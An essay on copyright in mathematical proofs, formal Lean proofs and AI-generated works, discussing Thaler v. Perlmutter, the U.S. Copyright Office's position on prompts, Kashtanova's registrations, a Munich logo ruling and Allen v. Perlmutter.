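> Suppose p₁, …, pₙ are all the primes, and let N = p₁⋯pₙ + 1. Some prime p divides N. If p were one of the pᵢ, it would divide N − p₁⋯pₙ = 1, which is impossible. So p is a prime we left out, a contradiction.

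The second is for readers who have not done any mathematics since school:

> If you pack 105 eggs in boxes of three, five or seven, none are left over, because 105 is 3 × 5 × 7. With 106 eggs, one is left over whichever of those sizes you use. But every whole number above one is divisible by a prime, so boxes of some other prime size must hold 106 eggs exactly. Boxes of two do, and so do boxes of 53. If you multiply the primes in any finite list and add one, the result is likewise divisible by a prime missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

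The third is in Lean, and uses definitions and results from mathlib, the main library of mathematics for that language:

```lean
import Mathlib

-- However far you have counted, a prime is still ahead.
theorem prime_ahead (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime := by
  have big : n.factorial + 1 ≠ 1 := by
    have := n.factorial_pos
    omega
  have newcomer := Nat.minFac_prime big
  refine ⟨_, ?_, newcomer⟩
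  by_contra small
  have old := Nat.dvd_factorial newcomer.pos (not_lt.mp small)
  exact newcomer.not_dvd_one
    ((Nat.dvd_add_right old).mp (Nat.minFac_dvd _))
```

The Lean version takes any number n, multiplies all the numbers from 1 to n, and adds 1. The result's smallest factor greater than 1 is prime. If that prime were no larger than n, it would divide both the product and the result, and therefore their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so there is a prime larger than every n. The table shows how a court would probably split up each version.

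| Version | What anyone may copy | What copyright might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture notes | The theorem, the argument, the formulas, and probably the sentences too, because there are few short ways to state these steps | Perhaps nothing |
| Eggs | The theorem, the argument, the arithmetic, and the general idea of explaining factors with containers | The wording, and the way it develops the example before stating the general rule |
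| Lean | The theorem, the argument, Lean's keywords, and library names such as `Nat.minFac_prime` | The comment, and possibly the choice of `newcomer`, `small` and `old` taken together |

Another teacher could explain the proof with marbles and bags without permission. Translating the whole egg passage into French would probably require permission, because a translator changes every word but keeps the author's sequence and details. Translating the lecture notes probably would not, because they contain so little besides the mathematics.

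The Osaka ruling and the word "procedure" in section 102(b) both favour treating each argument as an idea of its own, which copyright does not protect. Otherwise the first person to publish a proof could stop others from using its argument in their papers for life plus 70 years. The mathematician's lawyer would object that the argument was a choice. Euler proved that there are infinitely many primes by showing that the sum of their reciprocals grows without limit, and Furstenberg found a proof in 1955 that uses topology. If the idea is that the primes never run out, Euclid's argument is only one of several ways to express it, and merger does not apply. This objection assumes that a proof contains a single idea, which resembles the mistake that the *Altai* judges found in *Whelan*.

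### Whether a formal proof is a program

No court appears to have ruled on copyright in a formal proof, and there is little scholarship on it. One detailed discussion, *Licensing the Mizar Mathematical Library* (Alama, Kohlhase and colleagues, 2011), comes from users of Mizar, a proof-checking system, who had to choose a licence for a collection of formal proofs that dates from 1989. They had to decide whether an entry was more like a journal article or code.

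Mizar proofs resemble both articles and programs. A mathematician can read one and get some meaning from it, as with an article, but Mizar cannot check the proof, or even parse it, without the other entries it relies on, just as a program fails without its libraries. In HOL Light, another proof system, people write proofs directly in a general programming language. Under the *Curry–Howard correspondence*, on which Lean is built, a proof is a program and the statement it proves describes what the program returns. Alama and colleagues concluded that the difference between executable code and formal mathematics is "extremely tenuous, if it exists at all".

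The Lean version of Euclid's proof fits the American definition of a program well. The word `omega`, for instance, is an instruction to run a procedure that settles simple arithmetic, and the result of running the whole file is that Lean accepts the theorem. The definition does not require repeated use, so it does not matter that there is little reason to run a proof again once Lean has accepted it.

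In the United States, it matters little whether a formal proof counts as a program or an article, because both are literary works and section 102(b) applies to both. In the European Union, the classification can affect ownership. The Software Directive gives employers the economic rights in programs that employees write as part of their job, unless a contract provides otherwise. EU law has no general rule like this for articles, so a university might have a stronger claim to a lecturer's Lean files than to the paper that describes them.

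It is harder to say how much of a formal proof copyright can protect once a court has excluded the mathematics. Every step must pass the proof checker, but that requirement alone does not rule out originality, just as the rules of a sonnet still leave a poet plenty of choice. A Lean user can also show the court twenty different files that prove the same theorem, whereas Ho and Huang failed to present alternatives in time.

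But many of the differences between those files would not count as expression. Choosing one lemma (a smaller result used on the way to the main one) over another changes the argument, which is an idea. A proof that uses a lemma from mathlib has to use mathlib's name for it. Lean also requires a lemma to come before the theorem that uses it, which fixes part of the order. The shortest version may merge with the argument, as efficient code does under *Altai*.

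*What Is Copyrightable in Software?* (Duan, 2026) proposes a test that would make the division clearer. Code is a method of operating a computer, and Congress excluded methods of operation from copyright, so Duan would protect only the elements that do not affect how the program runs. These include comments, spacing, the names of certain variables, the order of some declarations, and the choice between equivalent ways of writing an instruction. Duan would not protect the names of subroutines, which other code uses to call them, or the way a programmer divides a task among subroutines.

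Under this test, copyright in the Lean proof would cover the comment and the local names. It would not cover the name `prime_ahead`, which later proofs would use to refer to the theorem, or any division of the work into lemmas. However, Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so a user could replace everything after the first `by` with a different valid argument and every later theorem would still check. In that sense the entire argument has no effect on what follows, and someone might claim all of it as expression under the test. That claim has to fail because section 102(b) excludes ideas as well as methods of operation. Duan's test is only a proposal, and courts that follow *Altai* may find more to protect in the structure of a long proof.

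Long formal proofs leave more room for creative choices. Someone who formalises a whole field must decide how general to make the definitions, how to divide the material into files, and what to explain in comments. The U.S. Copyright Office will register a compilation if its author selected or arranged the contents with some creativity, but generally not if the selection is exhaustive or the order obvious. A library that tries to include every standard result, in an order largely determined by logic, would have a weaker claim to protection as a compilation than a textbook with forty well-chosen theorems.

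The maintainers of these libraries act as though copyright applies. Files in mathlib normally begin with a copyright notice, a list of authors and a reference to the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change the material, including for profit, if they keep the notices. Mizar contributors assign their copyright to the Association of Mizar Users, which offers the library under two stricter, copyleft licences, the GNU General Public License for use as code and a Creative Commons licence for use as text.

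These notices do not show that copyright exists, because a licence has legal force only over uses that would otherwise need permission. The Mizar group also claimed that a new proof which relies on theorems in the library is a derivative work, so an author who distributes one must share it on the same terms. That claim is doubtful, because an author who only cites a theorem by name is using the theorem, which *Baker* and section 102(b) leave free. An author who copies pages of an earlier formal proof, however, may well need the licence.

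## The view that only a human who shapes the expression is an author

Mathlib files begin with a copyright notice. If an AI system wrote the text below it, the notice has no legal effect unless the law still treats someone as the author. Of the three main views on when the law should do so, the U.S. Copyright Office holds the strictest, which is that a person is the author of only the parts of a work whose expression that person determined, and nobody is the author of the rest.

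The Office first faced the problem in 1965. Abraham Kaminstein, who then ran it, wrote that the crucial question was whether a person had essentially authored the work, using the computer as "an assisting instrument", or a machine had "conceived and executed" the traditional elements of authorship. By those elements he meant literary, artistic or musical expression, and things such as selection and arrangement. Barbara Ringer, the head of the examining division, added that the Office could not refuse to register a work merely because someone had used a computer to make it.

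The Copyright Office was still asking Kaminstein's question in its January 2025 report. In 2024, it registered a work that passed this test, a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, performed the song, and an AI model built from Travis's earlier vocals converted the performance into Travis's voice while keeping Dupré's phrasing and dynamics. The Office treated the model as a tool because people had made the musical choices.

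Most people who ask an AI system for a picture or a program have conceived at least an outline of it, so the dispute is mainly about who executed the work.

### A machine named as author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, brought the courts the easiest version of the question. In May 2019 he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. On the form, he named the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as the only author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider. Each time he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the law should not require human authorship. A federal trial court upheld the refusal in 2023, and Thaler appealed to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

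In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) held for the court that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Act does not define "author", so she inferred its meaning from what Congress had assumed about authors. A copyright belongs to its author from the moment the work exists, so authors must be able to own property. The usual term runs until 70 years after the author's death, so authors must be mortal, and their widows, widowers and children can inherit certain rights. Authors can sign documents, and they have a nationality and a domicile. They can also form intentions, because joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines appear in the Act only as things that people own, use and repair.

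Millett conceded that no single item on this list is essential. An author may have no children, and in the nineteenth century copyright protected books by married women even though the law barred those women from owning the copyrights. She argued that the provisions taken together make much better sense if authors are human. She also relied on the human authorship rule that the Copyright Office wrote into its manual in 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act. And she cited CONTU, the commission that later recommended copyright for software, which called the computer an "inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do.

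CONTU's description supports the Office less than it seems to. If a computer does only what its user directs, the computer is not an author, but the user may well be. The Office denies authorship to people who write prompts for the opposite reason, that AI systems do a great deal their users never directed. CONTU's description is therefore good evidence against treating Thaler's machine as an author, but poor evidence against a user who claims to be one.

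In reply, Thaler cited a dictionary that defines an author as one that originates or creates something. Millett answered that a word in a statute takes its meaning from the provisions around it, and that on Thaler's reading the Act's reference to an author's widow would include a machine's widow. Thaler also pointed out that companies count as authors of works made for hire. Under the Act, however, an employer is only "considered the author", which Millett took to mean that authorship passes to the employer from a human who made the work.

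Finally, Thaler argued that refusing protection would discourage people from creating with AI. Millett replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people who use AI as an aid can still get a copyright. The Copyright Office was more worried about human authors. Universal Music had told it that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties, and the Office thought that protecting such material would make the problem worse. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that hardly any innovation in generative AI comes from the hope of owning the output. These arguments are convincing about machines and their developers but less so about users, some of whom might spend a week on a picture if they could own it and an hour if they could not.

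In court, Thaler also claimed that he was the author because he had built and directed the machine. He had not argued this before the Copyright Office, and the trial court held that he had waived the point. His appeal brief disputed that finding in a single sentence, so the D.C. Circuit did not consider the claim. Millett also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, and said that disputes about how much AI had contributed to a person's work were "neither here nor there". She described the human author as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". The decision did not depend on that phrase, but lawyers for AI users will probably quote it because it is broader than anything in the Office's report.

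On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler had asked whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, had urged the justices not to take the case. People on both sides of the debate had wanted the justices to clarify the law, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026).

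The refusal ends Thaler's case and leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in force. It is not a decision on the merits, so other appeals courts can still disagree, and it does not affect anyone who claims authorship through prompts. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a comment on the D.C. Circuit's ruling, welcomes the ruling in principle but predicts little practical effect. That seems right, since an applicant can avoid Thaler's problem by naming a human author on the form.

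### Why a prompt is not enough

The 2025 report is the main obstacle for applicants who do name themselves. The Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. A prompt describes what the user wants, which is an idea. A sufficiently creative prompt may itself be protected by copyright, but that copyright does not extend to the picture, just as copyright in a letter to a painter would not cover the painting.

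The Office took this reasoning from cases about commissioned work. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (*CCNV*, 1989), a nonprofit organisation conceived a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The Supreme Court treated the artist as an author because an author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The appeals court had left the trial court to decide whether the organisation was a joint author, but the Office reads the appeals court's opinion as holding that commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed directions were not enough. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, the case about commissioned software, the court likewise held that a customer does not become a joint author by describing what a work "should do or look like".

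In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a customer had asked a printer to turn a collection of maps into a single publication. The printer matched the scales, relettered the street names and marked the diving sites, all on specific instructions. The Third Circuit held that the customer was the author because the printer had not changed the substance of the customer's expression. It said that whoever carries out an author's instructions must be doing "rote or mechanical transcription". So a person can be the author of work that others carry out, if the others make no creative decisions.

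In each of these cases a court had to choose among people, so when the customer lost, the sculptor or programmer was still an author. If a prompt-writer loses, the work has no author, and none of these courts had to consider whether that was a good result. Still, the Supreme Court's definition requires an author to turn an idea into expression, even when no one else could claim authorship. The Office adds that a person who hires an artist can oversee and understand what the artist is doing, which users of AI generally cannot do with the AI.

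To show how much a prompt leaves open, the Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in foggy, stormy weather. The prompt also included terms about style and lighting, and the phrase "highly detailed wood". The picture had the glasses and the pipe but not the wood. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, none of which the prompt mentioned, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

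The example uses one prompt, run twice on one system, and phrases in it such as "8k" and "sharp focus" do not describe the cat. Many people write prompts this way, so the example is fair to them, but it hardly tests the "sophisticated prompts" that the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag had in mind when they told the Office that a detailed enough prompt should make its writer an author. The Office argues more generally that detailed prompts may contain the expression a user wants but do not control what the system does with it, and that some systems rewrite a prompt before acting on it.

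The Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts argued from section 102(b), which keeps methods out of copyright. One prompt can produce any number of pictures, and if the person who wrote it owned them all, the copyright would come close to covering a method of making pictures. This is a good reason not to let anyone own every possible output of a prompt, but it doesn't apply to a user who claims only one.

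A user may revise a prompt hundreds of times before reaching a picture. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association compared this to a painter who reworks a canvas until it looks right, and the Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel. The Copyright Office agreed with the Guild, describing users who revise and resubmit a prompt as "re-rolling" the dice. In its view, they get more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them, and under *Feist* their effort does not count. Japan's official 2024 guidelines, by contrast, list the number of attempts among the factors that bear on protection.

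The dice comparison fits a user who keeps submitting the same prompt better than one who changes it. If the user adds that the cat is a grey Persian facing left, most of the next pictures will probably show one, so the user has changed the odds. The Office could reply that this detail is just one more idea and that the system still does the drawing. That is a better argument than the dice comparison, but the Office does not say how many such ideas it takes to make up expression.

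A user might also rely on *authorship by adoption*, the theory that people become authors of unplanned results by accepting them as their own. The theory goes back to *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The court remarked that bad eyesight, or a clap of thunder that made the engraver jump, might produce a variation on the original, which the engraver could then adopt and copyright. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the Office that he would not extend this theory to AI output, because someone who goes into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one does not become its author.

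The Copyright Office agreed that adoption is not enough by itself. *Catalda* is easy to distinguish because an engraver who slips has cut the rest of the plate by hand, so the accident becomes part of a work already under way. Someone who accepts a finished picture from a machine has no such work under way.

Other commenters mentioned Jackson Pollock, who could not know exactly where his paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the texture, and carried out those choices with his own body. Similarly, a nature photographer who leaves a camera running has chosen its position, angle and exposure. The Supreme Court relied on similar choices when it upheld copyright in a portrait photograph in *Burrow-Giles* (1884). The Office considers how much the person controlled and does not require an author to be able to predict the result.

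### What a user of AI can still own

By January 2025 the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works that contain AI-generated material. Each registration covers only what a human contributed. People can contribute by creatively arranging AI-generated material, giving the system material of their own that remains in the output, or reworking the output.

The best-known example of arrangement is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that the artist Kris Kashtanova wrote, using the image generator Midjourney for the pictures. According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright*, the Office registered the book before it learned from press accounts how Kashtanova had made the pictures. In October 2022 it said it would cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show that the book was a work of human authorship. Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney was only a tool or, failing that, that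 the book was a compilation.

In February 2023 the Office rejected the argument about tools and accepted the one about compilation. It issued a narrower registration that covered the text and the way Kashtanova selected the pictures and arranged them with the text, but not the pictures themselves. On this view, other people may put any single picture from the book on a poster but may not reprint the pages. The Office generally refuses compilation claims for works with only two or three elements, so pairing one picture with one caption would not be enough.

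A month later Kashtanova obtained a registration for a single image, *Rose Enigma*. Kashtanova had drawn a mask-like face with roses by hand, then given the drawing to an AI system with a prompt asking for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head. The output still had the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of the stems, and all four leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed what the system had added, such as the shadows and the realistic modelling of the lips. The Office registered the drawing to the extent that it was "clearly perceptible" in the image and separable from the rest.

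The Office calls material like this drawing an *expressive input*, meaning that a human made it and it is still visible in the output. It is a stronger basis for claiming copyright than a prompt because the expression exists before the machine generates anything. The protection covers only that human expression, so someone who copied only the lighting and skin texture of *Rose Enigma* would take nothing of Kashtanova's.

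The U.S. Copyright Office's Review Board refused to register an image that Ankit Sahni had made from his own photograph, in *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023). According to the blog Internet and Technology Law, Sahni gave the photograph to an app called RAGHAV, chose Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style, and set a number for how strongly the app should apply it. The Board held that this gave him too little creative control over the result.

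The Copyright Office later explained the difference by saying that Sahni's photograph, unlike Kashtanova's drawing, is not clearly visible in the output. This distinction is weak, because style transfer normally changes the surface of a photograph but keeps much of its composition, which is a large part of what a photographer contributes. Kashtanova's disclaimer may explain more of the difference, since it left the Office little to register except the drawing.

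A court may soon have to decide the question. PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) reports that Sahni's company has sued in a federal court in California. India's copyright office registered the picture, *Suryast*, in 2020 with the app as co-author, but a year later it issued a notice withdrawing the registration.

A user who reworks an AI-generated picture by hand can own the copyright in the changes, if they are creative enough, but not in the picture underneath. South Korea's official 2023 guide has the same rule. Editing tools that themselves use AI are harder to classify. In Midjourney, a user can draw around part of a picture and write a new prompt for that part alone, which the company demonstrates by turning a trail through a meadow into a stream. The Copyright Office accepts that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can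 let users control which elements appear and where, so the result may qualify for protection.

Inside the outlined area, however, the user still relies on a prompt. If a prompt for a whole picture conveys only an idea, a prompt for its lower left corner presumably does too. But the user does decide where the stream goes. Someone who places twenty elements this way could reasonably claim copyright in the arrangement, much as Kashtanova could for *Zarya*, without owning the individual elements. This reading makes the Office's positions on prompts and editing tools consistent, although the Office does not state it explicitly.

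### The same view in Europe

European law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and European courts have so far reached similar results. A Prague court held in 2023 (the Copyright Office says 2024) that an AI tool cannot be the author of a work. The Copyright Office also describes a 2024 survey of EU member states, most of which thought that existing copyright principles were adequate for AI output and that it needed no additional protection. They agreed that AI-generated content could qualify for copyright only if the human input was "significant". The survey responses are not law, and they largely leave open how much human input is enough.

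A local court in Munich had to apply such a standard to actual prompts in a dispute over three logos, which it decided on 13 February 2026 (AG München, *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen*, 2026). Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author* describes the judgment as the first German ruling on whether a person who writes prompts is the author of the output. The parties knew each other and had argued about this subject. One made the logos with an AI system, put them on his website and warned the other that using them would risk a lawsuit. The other man copied them anyway. The court suspected that the two were litigating partly out of academic interest, but it heard the case.

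The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who chips at a stone and checks after each step whether it matches what he has in mind. The defendant said he was more like a customer placing an order. AG München accepted that prompting can make someone an author, even through a series of small changes. But the user has to prove that the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output, so that the result as a whole counts as the user's own original creation. Choosing among the system's suggestions is not enough, and the fact that the claimant had paid for a premium version did not help his case.

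His prompt for a logo showing a laptop and a law book was two lines asking for something simple but unusual, and the court found no creative choice in it. His prompt for an envelope in front of a building with columns was 1,700 characters long, but much of it was general, such as a request for a "modern, minimal, and distinctly original" design. Elsewhere he left decisions to the system, asking for navy blue and any other colours "if you deem them a good fit". The court compared the prompt to a written brief for a human designer.

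He had worked longest on a handshake combined with a bell. He picked one of four suggestions and then asked for changes. Some requests corrected obvious mistakes, such as a finger of the wrong skin colour. Others were vague, such as making the bell "look more artistic". In the most specific request, he asked for darker skin on the hand in a suit sleeve and lighter skin on the other hand, to represent diversity. The court held that these instructions only slightly adjusted a design that the system had largely determined.

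That last finding is fairly strict, because the claimant came up with the contrast between the hands, which gives the logo part of its meaning. But the contrast was still an idea, and an American court could have ruled the same way. The prompts were weak enough that a more generous court might also have dismissed the claim. The judgment is also from a local court and does not bind other courts.

The Munich test is more open to prompts than the American one. AG München looked at what the claimant had written and how much he had left to the system, so a more exact prompt might succeed with today's technology. But the test is stricter in another respect because, as the court worded it, the user's creativity must dominate the whole output. A person who contributed a real but minor part could have no copyright in Munich, while the U.S. Copyright Office would try to separate that part and register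 it.

### How much depends on the systems of early 2025

The Copyright Office limited its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology". It acknowledged that users may one day control AI output enough for their prompts to count as authorship, but also that systems that improve prompts automatically may leave users with less control. An applicant could therefore argue that the January 2025 finding has little bearing on newer systems.

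The cat example is a convenient test of this because the Office drew several different conclusions from it. Gemini did not produce the detailed wood that the prompt requested. That was a fault in the system, and such evidence becomes weaker as systems get better at following instructions.

The different cat in the second run was not strong evidence that the user lacked control. On some systems, a fixed seed would have kept the cat nearly the same without giving the user any more say in what it looked like. The Office had also said, in its discussion of Pollock, that predictability is not what matters.

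The prompt also left out the cat's breed, pose and expression, so even a system that followed every word perfectly would have to choose them. Better systems may in fact weaken the user's claim, since they can make a finished picture from a shorter request. For short prompts, then, the Office's conclusion is more secure than its own concession suggests. The invoice programmer's single paragraph would likewise leave nearly every line of code undecided, however good the agent was.

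The case against treating users as authors is weaker when their prompts are long and exact. If a user specified every visible feature and the system reproduced them all, the system's role would be like the printer's in *Andrien*, and the user should be the author. The Motion Picture Association told the Copyright Office that prompts might become this detailed as the technology improves. The Office accepted the principle but said that so much control would raise questions about how useful AI still was. That is a fair point about pictures, which are often easier to draw than to describe completely.

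The Office's rule works least well for the many prompts that fall between the cat and a complete description. When a user supplies a drawing, the Office separates the human part of the output from the machine's, but when a user supplies only words, it treats the whole output as the machine's. Gervais suggested to the Office that in exceptional cases expression in a detailed prompt could be directly perceptible in the output. If someone writes a four-line poem into a prompt and the system letters it onto a poster, the poem is surely still that person's. If the Office treated such passages as expressive inputs, it could apply the same test to words and drawings, and the result would depend much less on what AI systems could do in a given year.

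No appeals court has yet ruled on any of this. The Copyright Office's reading of the statute does not bind the courts, and the D.C. Circuit noted in *Thaler* that judges use their own "independent judgment" about what a statute means. The issue is before a federal court in Colorado in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, where an artist is challenging the Office's refusal to register a prize-winning picture he made with Midjourney, Law360 reports.

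## The view that the person directing the machine is the author

Jason Allen, the artist in the Colorado case, claims copyright in his whole picture, including everything Midjourney drew. He says he thought of the scene, steered Midjourney towards it with hundreds of prompts and decided when the picture was finished. On this second view, a person who directs a machine in that way is the author of what it makes.

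The view is most convincing when a user revises her instructions over many rounds, comparing each result with what she had in mind. She can't predict any single output, but she moves the series towards her idea and decides when to stop. A sports photographer has no more control over the players than she has over each output, and takes several hundred frames to keep one. The photographer is still regarded as its author, although light and a sensor formed the image.

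Recognising the user as the author also takes nothing away from another human author, whereas ruling for a client against a sculptor would. This is a reason for somebody to own the work, but that could equally be the company that built the system. To show that the user should own it, Allen has to show that directing a machine is a way of creating expression.

### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

His main precedent is *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and Burrow-Giles copied the portrait without permission. As Bomboy recounts, the company argued that photographs lacked human authorship because a machine produced them. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld Sarony's copyright.

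The justices relied on a finding that Sarony's picture came "entirely from his own original mental conception" and that he gave that conception visible form by posing Wilde, choosing and arranging the costume, draperies and accessories, arranging the light and shade, and evoking the expression on Wilde's face. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler as to When an AI-Generated Work* (2025), a Law.com article about Allen's case, reports his conclusion that courts should look for the creative elements a person controlled instead of for reasons to refuse.

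In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's lawyers agree that an author may use a machine and need not make the work by hand. But they say that nothing in Allen's account of his prompts was equivalent to posing a sitter or arranging draperies. That is hard to reconcile with his court papers, which describe him asking for women in Victorian dresses, each wearing a space helmet. A photographer who arranged this in a studio would get credit for the costumes. A better reply is that Sarony arranged particular draperies and could see their folds before he exposed the plate, whereas Allen named a kind of dress and left Midjourney to draw a particular one.

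When the Office rejected Allen's first request for reconsideration, it quoted the statement in *Burrow-Giles* that the author is the person "who has actually formed the picture". The justices had taken the phrase from an English case of 1883, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The full passage describes someone who supervises the arrangement and puts the sitters in position, which sounds like a director. But the claimants in *Nottage* owned a photographic business whose employee had photographed the Australian cricket team, and the judges held that the owners were not the authors. The passage therefore supports a claim to authorship by a person who directs the scene in detail, but not by one who only orders a picture of it.

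Allen also cites a law review article for the claim that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. The Office answers that the justices did not consider any such help. That is a fair description of the decision, but it leaves open whether such help would have changed the ruling.

A photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the photograph. *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013) concerned a photograph of a man carrying his daughter piggyback. The First Circuit held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, their clothing, or the church behind them against a bright blue sky. If courts treated users of AI like photographers, a user's copyright should exclude whatever the user did not choose, which could be most of the detail in Allen's picture.

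### Accidents, and whether an author can adopt them

Allen argues that he can claim the detail as well. Photographers benefit from luck, and he says that "accidental, luck-based creation has a long history of protectability". He relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, the 1951 case behind the theory of authorship by adoption.

The works in *Alfred Bell* were mezzotints of paintings in the public domain. A mezzotint is a print made from a metal plate that an engraver works by hand. The Second Circuit compared the engravers to translators and held that each print was a distinct version that "originated" with its maker. There was evidence that the engravers had not intended to imitate the paintings exactly. Their variations were therefore deliberate, and the court could have decided the case without its remark about bad eyesight and claps of thunder. A New York trial court later called the remark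 dictum, a comment that does not bind other courts.

The U.S. Copyright Office reads the remark narrowly. On its reading, engravers can claim authorship of their own accidental variations, but nobody becomes the author of someone else's expression by approving it. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. The Eleventh Circuit held that the builder was not their author. Allen concedes that someone who selects a shell on a beach may not become its owner.

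Jane Ginsburg and Luke Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines* (2019), object that treating adoption as authorship would give people rights in ideas. A person who sees that a chance result is worth keeping has had an idea about the result but has not made it. The same is true of Gervais's visitor, who finds the elephant painting in a gallery.

The gallery comparison works well for a user who accepts the first picture. It works less well after twenty rounds of changes, because a gallery visitor cannot have the elephant in a painting turned round. A user who asks for changes is more like a client with a painter, which makes the cases on commissioned work relevant again. Those cases are the more serious obstacle, and adoption does not help Allen overcome them, since clients approve finished work too.

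The theory is also too broad, because it would make an author of anyone who saved the first result of a three-word prompt. Allen has a better argument, reported in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, that his prompts were deliberate steps towards an image he already had in mind. *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales Corp.* (1945) gives this argument some support, because the Second Circuit doubted that anyone could separate "what is intended and what inadvertent in the work of genius". An artist who took deliberate steps need not account for every accident, but the steps must be the artist's own.

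### Allen v. Perlmutter

Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in 2022. He described it as showing women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera on a stage, before an audience and a window onto the world outside. It won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. On 21 September 2022 he applied to register it, naming himself as the sole author, and did not mention AI. But the picture had been in the national news, and the examiner, who had learned that Allen used Midjourney, asked for the prompts.

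Allen refused to disclose his prompts, saying that this could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive once people know how it works. Instead he described the kinds of things they covered, such as subject, type of scene, tone, use of colour, composition and period style. He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, and that each time Midjourney returned a grid of four candidates. He chose one and used a feature that produces four variations with a similar style and composition. After accepting one of these, he retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with Midjourney's upscaler and a second AI program, Gigapixel.

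The examiner agreed that Allen had added new creative authorship to Midjourney's image and offered to consider registration if he limited his claim to those additions. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application in December 2022. It rejected his requests for reconsideration in June and September 2023, according to the timeline in McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, and he sued a year later. In April 2025 his lawyer asked to leave the case, saying that Allen could not pay all the legal bills. The judge refused, and by the middle of the month Allen had hired the lawyer who was representing Stephen Thaler, Law360 reports.

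In August 2025 Allen asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. As *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler as to When an AI-Generated Work* describes the motion, he made five arguments:

- The law asks for very little creativity, and his picture has more than enough.
- The "traditional elements of authorship", which the Office took from Kaminstein's remarks of 1965, are the Office's own invention and appear nowhere in the statute.
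- The Copyright Act does not limit the tools an author may use, and its purpose is to encourage new works.
- He meets even the Office's test, since the Office acknowledged his influence on genre, tone, colour and style.
- By narrowing the meaning of "author", the Office has gone against the Constitution.

The first argument fails because the Office objected that most of the creativity was not Allen's, not that the picture lacked creativity, so the prize makes no difference. The second is better, because a phrase by a former head of the Office is not law. But the Office also relies on the Supreme Court's statement in *CCNV* that an author translates an idea into a fixed expression, and Allen has to satisfy that even without the phrase.

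The fourth argument depends on whether tone, genre and style are ideas. In the U.S. Copyright Office's cross-motion of January 2026, the government's lawyers say that they are, and that Midjourney turned them into expression. According to the Midjourney documentation they cite, the system will randomise anything users leave out, and a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. In another example, a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy.

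The lawyers also argue that Allen's 624 prompts count against him, because he would not have had to keep trying if he had controlled the image. They add that nothing suggests his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one, and that at each stage he could only accept or reject a whole image.

This part of the lawyers' argument is weaker. If the earlier results influenced the last prompt, they did so through Allen, who had seen them and could change his wording. His theory of authorship needs that kind of influence, which does not require the system to remember anything. The claim that he could only accept or reject results is also not quite right, because the lawyers' own account includes the variations feature, which he used to choose one image as the model for the next four. Their argument is stronger when they say that repetition alone proves effort, which does not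 earn copyright protection under *Feist*.

Allen's refusal to disclose his prompts may hurt his case more than any of this. The Copyright Office points out that he never told it he had specified the number of figures, the particular dresses, the background or the light sources. He describes his requests more specifically in his court papers, but a judge reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the evidence the agency had. Even a judge who thought detailed prompts could make someone an author would therefore have no prompts to examine.

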